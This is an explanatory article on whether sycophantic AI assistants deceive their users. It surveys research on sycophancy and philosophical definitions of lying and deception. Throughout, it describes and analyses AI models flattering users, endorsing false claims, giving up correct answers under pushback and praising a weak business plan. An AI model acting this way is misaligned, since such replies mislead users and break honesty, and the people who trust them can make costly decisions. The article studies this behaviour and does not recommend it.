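# Whether sycophantic AI counts as deception

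## Sycophantic replies and the question they raise

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user beyond what the evidence supports. People ask assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for facts, feedback and advice, and someone who trusts a sycophantic reply can come away with a false belief. Some researchers therefore class sycophancy as a form of deception. Others hold that deception requires an intention to mislead, and doubt that these programs have any intentions at all.

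The business-plan case, a constructed example, shows why the wording of a reply cannot settle whether the reply is deceptive. A user writes that she will quit her job on Friday to start a coffee subscription business, and that she has never been so excited about anything. She pastes in her plan, which is weak because it assumes that one in ten households in her town will sign up within a year and leaves out the cost of finding customers. The assistant replies, "This is an excellent plan. You've thought it through, and you're ready."

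Four different things could lie behind that reply.

| | The assistant's own rating of the plan | Why it praises the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Weak | So that the user will think the plan is good |
| Case 2 | Weak | By trained habit: an excited message sets off praise |
| Case 3 | Good, because the user's enthusiasm has changed the rating | The praise matches the rating |
| Case 4 | None | Praise is the usual continuation of a message like hers |

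The user sees the same words in all four cases, and the danger to their savings is the same. Yet Case 1 looks like a lie, while Case 3 looks more like a friend who got carried away. "Rating" here means whatever inside the system functions as a judgement about the plan. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model has anything of the kind.

### The main forms

The most studied form of sycophancy is agreement with a false claim. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model replies that the user is brilliant and that the answer is 5. A wrong answer like this counts as sycophancy only if the model would otherwise have answered correctly. The researchers therefore asked the same questions without any sign of what the user thought or wanted, and kept only those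 the model answered correctly.

A model can also begin with the right answer and abandon it under pushback. Suppose it names Canberra as the capital of Australia, the user writes "Are you sure? I think it's Sydney", and the next reply gives Sydney. The user has expressed doubt but given no evidence. Changing an answer is often right, though. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change by the support available when the model made it, regardless of whether the new answer is correct. By that standard, a model that gives up a true answer because a credible source contradicts it has not been sycophantic.

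A model can give undeserved praise even when the user has claimed nothing false. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) describe a user, introduced as a therapist, whose moral reasoning about being a physician amounted to little more than saying that being there seems better than walking away. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called this thoughtful and well-reasoned. To measure excess praise, the researchers score the quality of the contribution (V) and the ability one would expect of that person (E), each between 0 and 1. The warranted praise, W, rises with V − E up to a ceiling. The excess is the praise in the reply, P, minus W, or zero if P is less than W. A cheerful "great job" for simple arithmetic is therefore fine for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. The formula does not include the model's own assessment of the work, so the business-plan reply scores the same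 in Cases 1 to 4.

Assistants also validate people's conduct, as when a man writes that he skipped his brother's wedding over the seating plan and the assistant answers that he was right to put himself first. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) cites comparisons drawn from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault. Human commenters often pointed out the writer's own responsibility, while models of roughly GPT-4's generation tended to offer empathy and pass over the wrongdoing. It is harder to name a fact that these replies get wrong, which matters to whether they count as deception.

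These behaviours may not share a cause. In experiments from 2025, Vennemeyer and colleagues examined the numbers a model computes while it processes text, and found separate patterns for agreement with false claims, agreement with true ones, and praise. Strengthening one pattern changed the matching behaviour but barely affected the others. An explanation of why a model agrees with a wrong sum may therefore not explain why it praises a bad business plan.

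### A term without settled borders

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters the powerful for his own gain. Recent AI research mostly uses the term for the behaviour regardless of motive, and applies it to a wider range of behaviour. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying over Time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that measure agreement with factual errors, endorsement of users' actions in personal conflicts, support for their political views, and failure to question how they frame a request for advice.

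*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest classification of sycophantic behaviours. It reviews 70 papers published between 2023 and 2026 and sorts the behaviours by whether the reply favours the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it does so explicitly or by implication, through framing, omission or tone. Two of the researchers classified every paper independently and agreed on 88.3% of the decisions. The numbers below are counts of papers, and a paper can appear in several cells.

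| What the reply favours | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Position: checkable claims | Contradicts a correct answer in favour of the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting a flawed premise (11) |
| Position: opinions and values | Adopts or validates the user's view (30) | Selects, hedges or omits in the user's favour (16) |
| Person: traits | Praises the user's ability, character or work (12) | Defers to the user or lowers the standard (1) |
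| Person: emotions | Endorses feelings whether or not they are warranted (11) | Withholds uncomfortable feedback to keep the user at ease (5) |

The business-plan reply is mainly an example of explicit praise for the user's work, which 12 papers cover, while 44 cover the factual case. Much of the best evidence on sycophancy therefore concerns sums and quiz questions, and applying it to advice requires a further argument.

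The same team asked 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written papers in the review, to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Almost all (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed much less on what it is. Their average ratings produced a very stable ranking (reliability of 0.96, where 1 is perfect), but the reliability of any single expert's ratings was only 0.18.

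Switching from a correct to an incorrect answer after pushback scored highest, at 2.13, followed by unwarranted praise at 1.74. Leaving out feedback that could hurt the user's feelings scored 0.39, with widely varying ratings, and deferential language scored 0.21. Ye and colleagues conclude that experts recognise sycophancy toward a position whether it is open or implied, but sycophancy toward a person mainly when it is open. This pattern is somewhat fragile, because it lost statistical significance when the team counted all negative ratings as neutral.

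In a contrast that bears directly on deception, the experts rated presenting information selectively to support the user's stated opinion at 1.75, far above omitting feedback to spare her feelings. But an assistant that didn't mention the costs missing from the business plan could be doing either. The experts seem to be responding partly to the purpose of the omission, which the text of a reply does not reveal.

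The loose definition of sycophancy also affects how models rank. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and the acceptance of users' framing in advice.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, try to draw the border with three conditions, all of which a reply must meet:

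1. The user gives a cue, by expressing or implying a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves.
2. The reply moves toward that cue, for example by endorsing it, building on it or offering praise without grounds.
3. The move makes the reply epistemically worse. It might show more certainty than the evidence allows, or leave out a correction that the user needed.

Nothing in the list requires a false statement. In one example from Li and colleagues, a user complains that an adviser is overreacting and says the introduction to a paper is already clear enough for a top conference. A sycophantic assistant agrees that the adviser is too cautious and suggests not spending much time on revision. The introduction may be ready, but the assistant is at fault for giving a confident verdict without grounds for it. Li and colleagues concede that a definition tied to factual error would be easier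 to apply consistently, but it would not cover this reply.

The evidence that people can apply the conditions is thin so far. Three annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, labelled 48 invented exchanges and agreed moderately on the final label (Krippendorff's alpha 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed least on whether the user had given a cue.

Under this definition, a sycophantic reply can be true, and if it also leaves the user with only true beliefs, it has deceived nobody. The business-plan reply meets the definition's conditions in every version because those conditions concern the exchange itself. The user's excitement is the cue, the praise follows it, and the warning about customers is missing. Calling the reply sycophantic therefore does not show whether it belongs to Case 1 or Case 3.

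Germani and Spitale would drop the word "sycophancy". They argue that "sycophant" has always referred to a person who acts for a purpose, even as its meaning has changed since ancient Athens, and that language models have no interests, social aims or concept of advantage. They propose "complacent" for a system that fails to challenge the user. Their warning about the word is fair, but as an argument about deception it assumes that models have no aims, which is the point in dispute. Case 1 never happens if no model has aims of any kind, whatever people call the behaviour, but "complacent" is a poor description of any models that do have them. Ye and colleagues more cautiously use "sycophancy" for a pattern in outputs and leave intent open, since most experiments cannot observe it.

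### What a language model is, and what preference training rewards

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The model writes a reply one small piece of text at a time, running again on the lengthened text after each addition. Every answer therefore depends on both the trained weights and the text so far, including everything the user has written.

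This procedure allows the model to praise a business plan without first judging it, so Case 4 is a real possibility. It also allows the model to judge the plan first, and the computation may well include something that tracks the plan's quality.

A model trained only to continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on people's preferences. Preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually runs like this:

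1. The model produces two or more replies to the same message.
2. People mark which reply they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, so that it can score far more replies than people could read.
4. Developers adjust the assistant's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

In preference training, raters score the model's replies. A rater who enjoys hearing that her plan is excellent scores that reply higher whether or not the plan deserves the praise, and training then strengthens whatever in the model produced the reply. In a survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of the experts agreed that preference training is the primary cause of sycophancy.

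Even if they are right, that would not distinguish the four cases, because a calculated lie, a reflex and a sincere mistake get the same score if they produce the same words. Shapira and colleagues argue that when models accept users' factual errors, it is often because they give the user's word too much weight as evidence, which is closer to Case 3 than to seeking approval.

### An order of judgement

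Disputes over whether a sycophantic reply deceives tend to run several questions together. They are easier to settle in a fixed order.

1. Name the false belief. In the business-plan case the obvious one is that the plan is good enough to give up a salary for. The user may also believe that the assistant weighed the plan and came out in its favour, which is true in Case 3 and false in the others. If nobody can name a false belief, there is nothing for the reply to have deceived her about.
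2. Choose a definition of deception. The strict definition is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Intention-free definitions allow something to deceive through its effect or its function.
3. Check what the model takes to be true. The strict definition cannot apply unless the model in some sense takes the plan to be weak. A definition that looks only at the effect on the user can skip this check.
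4. Check why the model replied as it did. A weak rating combined with praise fits both Case 1 and Case 2, and only in Case 1 is the praise there to change the user's mind.
5. Ask about the company and the harm separately. A company can mislead its customers through a model that intends nothing, and a reply can cost someone her savings without deceiving her.

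## Applying the strict definition: intentionally causing a false belief

Many philosophers hold that deception must be intentional. James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) presents the strict definition as the traditional one. The dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", is much wider and would count a white object that looks red in a certain light as a deceiver.

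The strict definition has three parts. The hearer must form a false belief. The speaker must believe that what it conveys is false (the belief condition) and must say it to make the hearer believe it (the intent condition). Mahon's examples show why each part is included.

Sophie knows she has homework but tells Nicole she doesn't, and Nicole doesn't believe her. Sophie has lied, but she hasn't deceived Nicole, because "deceive" is a success verb like "persuade". A lie can even leave its hearer with a true belief. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner who thinks his comrade is hiding with cousins tells his interrogators that the man is in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, and they arrest him.

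Under the belief condition, an honest mistake does not count as deception. For example, Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so. She wants him to believe it, and he ends up with a false belief, but she has not deceived him, because she believes it too.

Suppose instead that Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Steffi knows which Lewis the talk is about, so she would recognise Paul's belief as false. But she didn't intend to cause that belief, so the intent condition isn't met.

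Some philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, count such accidents as deception. Those who disagree say that Steffi misled Paul but did not deceive him, since a person can mislead someone without meaning to.

### Beliefs the user already holds

Read literally, the definition fits sycophancy badly, because a sycophantic reply usually agrees with something the user already thinks. The user who wrote that 18 − 12 is 5 believed it before the model agreed, and the woman with the coffee plan was already excited when she asked.

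The philosopher Thomas Carson's amendment, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, solves this by including cases where the deceiver causes someone to persist in a false belief. Without it, a swindler who only reassured people who were already wrong would not count as deceiving them. Under Chisholm and Feehan's test, such a case counts as deception if the person would otherwise have given up the belief. A looser test requires only that they would have been more likely to give it up.

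Whether the assistant deceived the user in the business-plan case can depend on which test is used. Suppose she would have stayed just as sure of her plan and resigned on Friday whatever the assistant replied. On the first test, the praise did not deceive her about the plan, even if the assistant was trying to deceive her. On the looser test, it did, provided a frank reply would have given her some chance of reconsidering.

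### Lying, misleading with true words, and leaving things out

On the traditional definition, a person lies when they tell someone something they believe is false, intending the listener to believe it. Deception does not require a false statement, or any statement. A homeowner can deceive a thief by packing a suitcase in front of him to make him think the house will be empty.

True statements can deceive too. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. If John concludes, as she intended, that she hasn't seen him, she has deceived him without lying, which philosophers call paltering.

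An assistant could do the same with the coffee plan by writing, "With one in ten households signed up, you'd have a very healthy business." That may well be true, and someone who checked the reply sentence by sentence would find no error, but the reply suggests to the user that one in ten is a realistic figure.

Omission is harder to classify. On the traditional view, nobody can lie by saying nothing unless silence is an agreed signal. Silence can deceive, but philosophers disagree about when it does. Chisholm and Feehan count keeping someone from a true belief as deception. Mahon objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this leaves the person ignorant rather than mistaken. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from thinking it is Riga.

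The business plan leaves out the cost of finding customers. If the user has never thought about that cost and the assistant doesn't mention it, then on Mahon's view she is merely ignorant of it. But the assistant also told her, "You've thought it through, and you're ready." That implies that nothing important is missing, which is false. So even on Mahon's view, the reply can give her a false belief, and the omission helps sustain it.

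### Two false beliefs in one reply

"This is an excellent plan" can give the user a false belief about the plan and another about what the assistant thinks of it. In a human lie, the second belief often leads to the first. The philosopher David Simpson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, says the liar wants the hearer's trust to mislead her about his view of some matter, and that mistake to mislead her about the matter itself. Praise works similarly, because it is evidence that the plan is good only if it reflects some assessment of the plan.

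A speaker can also aim at the second belief alone. A crime boss tells a henchman he suspects of informing, "There are no informants in my organization." The boss wants the henchman to think that the boss believes this, but doesn't expect the henchman to believe it.

In the business-plan case, the user can be right about the plan and wrong about the assistant's opinion of it, or vice versa. Suppose the assistant rates the plan weak but calls it excellent, and the plan turns out to be sound because her town is full of coffee drinkers. She then has a true belief about the plan and a false one about the assistant's rating. If the assistant praised the plan in order to make her think it was impressed, it deceived her only about its view. In Case 3, she is wrong about the plan but right that the assistant rates it highly.

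The second belief, about the assistant's own judgment, matters most when it is hard to identify a factual error in the reply. For example, an assistant tells a man who skipped his brother's wedding that he was right to put himself first. People may disagree about whether anything could make that claim false. But the reply also implies that the assistant has considered his account and sides with him, which is either true or false. White lies between people work the same way. Teresa asks her husband whether her new dress looks good, and he says yes, though he thinks it is ugly and too tight. Even if there is no fact about whether the dress looks good, she now has a false belief about his opinion.

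Some polite falsehoods deceive nobody. When a servant says "Madam is not at home", the visitor understands that it is a bad time to call. If users heard "excellent plan" as the same kind of pleasantry, they would form no false belief about the plan or the assistant, but a woman about to give up her salary is unlikely to hear it that way.

As *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* explains, the philosopher John Danaher separates a robot's deception about the outside world from its deception about itself. A robot can deceive about itself by hiding a state it has ("hidden state deception") or suggesting one it lacks ("superficial state deception"). Cases 1 and 2 are hidden state deception because the reply hides a low rating, while Case 4 is superficial state deception because the reply suggests a rating that doesn't exist. These labels are based on what the user gets wrong, so they can't show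 whether anything intended the error.

### Whether language models believe or intend anything

A system without beliefs or intentions cannot deceive under the strict definition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs or intentions in the relevant sense.

Emily Bender and colleagues, who coined the phrase "stochastic parrot", take the most sceptical position. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026, work in progress) summarises their argument that a language model's output has no meaning of its own and no intention behind it. They reason that people use language to convey what they mean to a listener who shares some common ground with them, while a language model only computes a plausible continuation of a text from statistical patterns. If this is right,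 every business-plan reply from a language model belongs to Case 4.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply in *Deflating Deflationism* that beliefs and desires may require much less than the sceptics suppose, though they are more cautious about consciousness. They start from an argument by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad that if we would attribute a mind to a lifelong pen pal from the letters alone, it would be arbitrary to stop doing so on learning that the pen pal was a machine. On this view, we should attribute a mind by default, and the sceptic has to give a reason not to.

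One such reason is that models fail at tasks that anyone with the relevant ability would manage, such as counting the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a model may receive the word in chunks like "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. In that case, the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also fail in predictable ways. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, without noticing that it was Noah's ark. A failure is evidence against an ability only when lacking that ability is the best explanation for the failure.

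This is a good answer to the argument from errors, but it isn't enough to establish Case 1, because a model could have many beliefs and still have none about this particular plan.

*AI Deception* (2023) makes a more positive case for AI beliefs by appealing to functionalism, the view that a system has beliefs and goals if it has sufficiently complex capacities of the right kind, whatever it is made of. The paper borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which electric circuits gradually replace a person's neurons while performing the same functions. It concedes that applying this reasoning to current AI systems is controversial.

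Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman instead ask which theory best explains a model's behaviour. According to Berger and Dung, Goldstein and Lederman would ascribe beliefs and desires to a model if the theory that does so has the best combination of accuracy, precision and ease of use. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the stronger view that models are full intentional agents. Suppose an assistant praises the coffee plan, finds a new argument each time the user voices a doubt, and stops arguing once she is convinced. The theory that it wants her to think the plan is good would predict that behaviour better than a list of the phrases it uses most.

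Murray Shanahan and colleagues instead explain such behaviour as role play. They imagine a dialogue agent with a malicious prompt to sell cars for more than they are worth, and suppose that the true values are encoded in its weights. The agent behaves like a dishonest salesman, but in their account the belief and the intention belong to the salesman, a character the model plays, much as Hamlet's beliefs belong to Hamlet and not to the actor. They call this "role play all the way down" because, unlike a human actor, the model has no separate beliefs of its own behind the character.

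Some model output is hard to read any other way. Berger and Dung cite a GPT model that, when asked what made it anxious, described its heart racing and palms sweating at the thought of public speaking.

Chalmers gives the best reply to the role-play view. If a model never drops a character, ascribing beliefs to the model yields the same predictions as ascribing them to the character, so someone who ascribes beliefs for their predictive value has no reason to deny them to the model. Chalmers says that such a model "realizes" the character. His reply has some force when models give ordinary advice, because developers train them to keep to a single character, the helpful assistant.

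Defenders of role play can answer that models sometimes switch characters, and that nobody has settled how much persistence would be enough. They can also raise Berger and Dung's central problem against anyone who infers a mind from behaviour, which is that a good enough role-player acts like the real thing in a very wide range of situations. Examining the model's internals may not help either, since a pattern that looks like the belief "this plan is weak" could be the model's representation of what its character believes.

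The theatre comparison is weaker when applied to the audience. In one experiment that Berger and Dung discuss, a model told to act as a secret agent tries to deceive "Mr. President", who is part of the story. The woman with the coffee plan is not part of a story, so if a character deceives her, she has a real false belief and may lose real money. The role-play view changes what we should call the deceiver, but it does not reduce the harm to her.

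Applying the strict definition doesn't require settling all this. Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" and "quasi-intention" for states we ascribe because they explain and predict behaviour, whether or not they are beliefs and intentions in a fuller sense. If such states are enough, evidence could show whether a reply meets the two conditions. Anyone who requires more, and doubts that models have it, will find no strict deception by a model in any of the four cases.

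### What ordinary speakers say

Most people are willing to say that a robot lies. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) recruited 399 people in the United States online and analysed the answers of 333. Each read one version of a story about Ken, a London hotel receptionist who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot able to make its own decisions. When a guest asks to speak to the manager, Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want anyone to disturb her, and he says she is not in the hotel. She is in her office in half the versions, but in the others she has gone out without Ken's knowledge, so what he says is true.

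| Share who said that Ken | Human, statement false | Robot, statement false | Human, statement true | Robot, statement true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| intended to deceive | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| actually deceived the guest | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

Kneer plots the last two sets of answers without printing the percentages, so those rows come from his regression coefficients. When the statement happened to be true, people said more often that the human intended to deceive than that the robot did. This was the only statistically significant difference between human and robot in the table. People blamed the robot about as much as the human.

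The answers follow the philosophers' distinction between lying and deceiving quite closely. Most people said Ken could lie with a true statement, but few said he had deceived the guest with one. In the false versions, roughly eight percentage points more people called the statement a lie than saw an intention to deceive. Some of them may not require that intention to call a statement a lie.

The experiment has a serious limit when applied to sycophancy. Participants read what Ken thought, so they did not have to decide whether a robot can think. The story did not mention an intention, but most participants inferred one because Ken had said the opposite of what he believed. That inference is natural when the speaker is a receptionist but unsafe when it is an assistant, because the assistant in Case 2 also says the opposite of its own rating and does so from trained habit.

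Related studies suggest that people mean such descriptions literally, at least when morality is at stake. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), by Kneer and Michael Stuart, found that participants generally ascribed a guilty mind to individual humans, groups and artificial agents to the same degree. Kneer reports that most people also rejected a weaker option that put the machine's "knowledge" in scare quotes. But people's willingness to attribute mental states to machines depends on context. They may accept an artificial agent's painting as art and still deny that the agent wanted to make a painting.

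Rosero et al. (2024) later studied how people judge Danaher's three kinds of deception. According to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, each of the 498 participants read about a robot that deceived someone about the outside world, hid a state it had, or suggested one it lacked. They rated hiding a state as the most deceptive and approved of it least. Rosero et al. also report that participants attributed this kind more to the designers than to the robot. People may likewise disapprove of assistants that hide a low rating, though a story about a robot differs from a chatbot's compliment.

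Kneer argues that, for practical purposes, what matters is how ordinary people understand minds, since that determines how they treat robots. This is a reasonable basis for predicting whom users will blame, but it cannot show that an assistant meets the belief and intent conditions, because people can agree on what "lie" means and still be wrong about what happens inside a machine.

### The four cases under the strict definition

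The verdicts below are based on the assumptions that quasi-beliefs and quasi-intentions are enough, and that the praise causes the user to start or keep believing in her plan.

| | Takes the plan to be weak | Praises it so that she will think it good | What she gets wrong about the assistant's view | Strict verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Yes | Yes | Thinks it rates the plan highly | Deception |
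| Case 2 | Yes | No | Thinks it rates the plan highly | Not deception |
| Case 3 | No | Possibly, as a sincere adviser would | Nothing | Not deception |
| Case 4 | No, it has no rating | No | Thinks it has judged the plan | Not deception |

Case 1 meets every part of the definition. The assistant probably also deceives her about its own view of the plan, since the praise persuades her largely by seeming to report that view. If she doesn't believe the praise and takes the plan to an accountant, the assistant has lied to her without deceiving her.

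People are most likely to resist the verdict on Case 2, where the assistant rates the plan weak but calls it excellent. On the traditional definition this is not a lie, because the assistant doesn't say it in order to make the user believe it. But some philosophers think that lying requires no such intention. A frightened witness who gives false testimony that he expects nobody to believe still seems to be lying. The philosopher Roy Sorensen defines lying as "asserting what one does not believe". On his definition Case 2 is a lie, provided that a model can assert things at all, which Williams and colleagues list as another open question. So the assistant could lie to the user and mislead her without deceiving her in the strict sense, which requires it to intend that she believe the praise, not just foresee that she will.

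In Case 3 the assistant passes on its own error, as Steffi did when she was wrong about Friday's talk. The user may also wrongly assume that her excitement didn't influence the rating, but the assistant isn't trying to make her believe that.

Case 4 fails the belief condition as it stands, because an assistant with no rating of the plan doesn't believe that it is weak. Carson considers a looser condition, which requires only that the deceiver doesn't believe the claim is true. It covers Michael, who has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. The bridge is dangerous, and it seems right to say that he deceived her. But Michael set out to convince Gertrude, whereas the praise in Case 4 is only the usual continuation of a message like the user's. If an assistant had no rating of the plan but still aimed to persuade the user that it was good, that would be deception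 under Carson's version but not under the traditional definition.

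## Separating the wish to please from the intention to mislead

Case 1 differs from Case 2 only in why the assistant praises the plan. A common explanation of sycophancy is that the assistant wants to please, which sounds harmless. An assistant with that motive might not intend to mislead the user, just as a polite guest who praises a meal doesn't intend to mislead the cook. But perhaps nobody can please someone with praise without trying to get them to believe it, in which case an assistant that wants to please this way would also intend to mislead. Human flatterers raise the same problem, and philosophers wrote about them long before AI assistants existed.

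### Pleasing for its own sake and pleasing for gain

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes people who praise everything and never object because they think they have a duty to cause no pain. He calls such a man obsequious if he has no further aim, and a flatterer if he does it for money or the things money buys. The quarrelsome man, at the opposite extreme, objects to everything and doesn't care whom he hurts. Aristotle has no name for the man between these extremes, who behaves like a good friend but need not feel affection for the people he deals with. This man prefers to give pleasure, but he refuses to go along with people when that would do them serious harm, and he will cause a small pain now for the sake of a great pleasure later.

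The woman with the coffee plan could use an adviser like that. Her assistant seems more like the obsequious man, since it gains nothing from its compliments. It could still be deceiving her, because Aristotle classifies people by what they hope to gain, whatever they believe. The obsequious man may know that the speech he is praising was dull, and the flatterer who wants money may believe his own praise. An assistant with no interests of its own could therefore still belong to Case 1.

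More than four centuries later, Plutarch's *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* ("How to tell a flatterer from a friend", 1927 translation) offered a practical test, which is to change your opinion and see whether the other person follows. If you criticise a man you used to praise, the flatterer will say that he took a dislike to him long ago. If you then praise the man again, the flatterer will share your pleasure. If you announce that you are leaving public life, he will say you should have left years ago, and if you return, he will say that a life of ease was pleasant but inglorious. Plutarch wants a friend who decides for himself rather than one who nods whenever he does.

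An assistant that called the coffee plan excellent for an excited user and reckless for a worried one would fail Plutarch's test, but it could fail in any of the four cases. A calculating assistant would adapt its praise to the listener. Excitement alone might trigger a trained habit of praise. The user's mood might change the assistant's rating of the plan. Or the assistant might write the usual continuation of each message, which is different for a worried message than for a happy one. Failing the test shows that the praise depends on the user, which is a good reason to distrust it, but provides little evidence about which case applies.

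Plutarch accepts that some imitation is innocent. He reports that people who spent time with Plato used to copy his stoop, and says a true friend can pick up a fault through close acquaintance, as one catches an eye infection. This is close to Case 3. He also knew a man who divorced his wife after a friend had divorced his own, but kept visiting his former wife in secret until the friend's wife found out. What the man did when his friend wasn't watching showed that he was pretending. Evidence that an assistant is hiding a low rating would likewise have to come from somewhere other than its praise.

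### What a flatterer needs the other person to believe

Flattery is praise that someone gives to please or win favour rather than because the other person deserves it. Eylon and Heyd (2008), in *Flattery*, compare it with bribery. A hundred gold coins are worth the same whatever the briber wants in return, but a compliment loses its value once the hearer discovers that the speaker only wanted a favour. The flatterer therefore succeeds only if he hides his purpose and the hearer believes the compliment is honest.

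The hearer's false belief needn't be about the thing the flatterer praises, since he may pick a compliment he knows to be true. Eylon and Heyd argue that the hearer still learns nothing from it, because the flatterer would just as readily have said something false if that had served him better. Similarly, an assistant that praises every business plan gives the user no information about hers, even if hers is sound. She would be mistaken to take the praise as a judgement of her plan, because the assistant would have written it anyway.

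Eylon and Heyd then separate two types of flatterer, which they compare to a snake and a dog. The snake is manipulative. He knows what he wants and studies his victim's vanity to get it. The dog grovels because he longs for attention from someone above him. He is partly sincere, and his motives are not clear even to himself. Eylon and Heyd say he does not intend to deceive anyone, though he may well be deceiving himself.

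Elsewhere, the same article calls flattery itself an act of deception. Under the strict definition, the two statements can't both be right, because the dog flatters without intending to deceive. The snake deceives under that definition, but the dog at most misleads.

Eylon and Heyd present the two types as ends of a scale. They add that even cynical flatterers turn obsequious once flattery becomes a habit. A shop assistant may start telling customers "that really suits you" to sell coats, and ten years later hear herself say it to someone who is only trying one on for fun. She then resembles Case 2, except that she once had the purpose that the habit now serves. An AI assistant can get the habit from training without ever having had that purpose.

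In communication research, *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) treats flattery as related to deception but distinct from it. It argues that deception centres on making up false information or deliberately creating false beliefs, whereas flattery often exaggerates something partly true or plays down a fault. This is a poor reason for separating them, because a true remark can also deceive, as Mary's did when she misled John about Valentino. If a man praises the one good page of a report so that its author will think the whole report is good, he is deceiving her.

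Du and colleagues give another reason, which applies only to machines. They argue that human flatterers pursue goals, while AI systems lack intentions and become sycophantic because of their training data and the objectives developers set. If so, no sycophantic reply is strictly deceptive. But this argument depends on the disputed claim that models have no intentions, and it gives no reason to think that flattery would be innocent if the flatterer did have them.

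### The argument from pleasing to misleading

Suppose an assistant can have aims, and one of them is to please the user. One could then argue that it must also intend to mislead her whenever it praises work it rates as weak.

1. The assistant praises the plan in order to please the user.
2. The praise will please her only if she believes it.
3. Whoever aims at a result, and relies on a particular step to reach it, aims at that step too. So the assistant aims to make her believe the praise.
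4. The assistant takes the praise to be false.
5. So it aims to make her believe something that it takes to be false. If it succeeds, it has deceived her in the strict sense.

If the argument works, wanting only to please is no defence against the charge of deception, and an assistant with that wish and a low rating belongs to Case 1.

The strict definition of deception doesn't require wanting the other person to be wrong, so an assistant can meet it even if it would be just as happy for the user's plan to turn out well. A seller who calls a car's failing gearbox "solid as a rock" would be delighted to hear that it had somehow mended itself, but he still intends the buyer to believe that the gearbox is sound when he thinks it isn't.

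Step 4 limits which cases the argument covers. In Case 3 the assistant rates the plan highly, so it can want to please the user and still be sincere. In Case 4 it has no rating to contradict. The dispute about Cases 1 and 2 is about steps 2 and 3.

### Praise that pleases without belief

Step 2 is too strong, because people sometimes enjoy flattery that they see through. Eylon and Heyd quote George Bernard Shaw's remark, "What really flatters a man is that you think him worth flattering." A minister who knows that a junior official is praising his speech to win favor can still enjoy the proof that the official needs him. The official has then pleased the minister without giving him a false belief about the speech. Eylon and Heyd treat such pleasure as parasitic on the normal kind. It comes from being important enough to flatter, or from some honest admiration in the compliment.

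Shaw's explanation doesn't transfer easily to machines, because a computer doesn't flatter people to get a promotion. Yet Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from a computer made people feel better and rate the computer more highly, even when they recognised that the feedback was insincere or inaccurate. Du and colleagues suggest that people respond to computers as social actors without thinking about it. An assistant could then improve a user's mood even if she didn't believe its praise, so it would not always have to aim to be believed in order to aim to please.

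The studies are compatible with a weaker version of step 2, in which praise usually pleases the hearer more when she believes it. How much more depends on what she wanted. Some of the pleasure of a compliment comes from its warmth, and a user may enjoy that even from a machine she knows praises everyone. The rest comes from the information it seems to contain. The woman with the coffee plan is about to give up her salary, and she welcomes "this is an excellent plan" mainly as evidence that she won't regret doing so. If she thought the assistant wrote the same to everyone, most of her relief would disappear. Step 2 is therefore much more plausible for her than for someone showing off a holiday photo.

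Polite formulas such as "Madam is not at home" look like another exception. The recipient of a letter signed "your obedient servant" doesn't take the phrase literally. Eylon and Heyd hold that mere politeness is a matter of convention, and that nobody holds it to the standard of truth. They also draw on social psychologists who note that praise stops working as flattery if the hearer takes it for a polite gesture. So formulas can make an exchange go smoothly without being believed, but they don't work as flattery. The "Great question!" that opens some assistants' replies may have become a formula of this kind. A user who skims past it has not formed a false belief about her question, and it probably hasn't pleased her much either.

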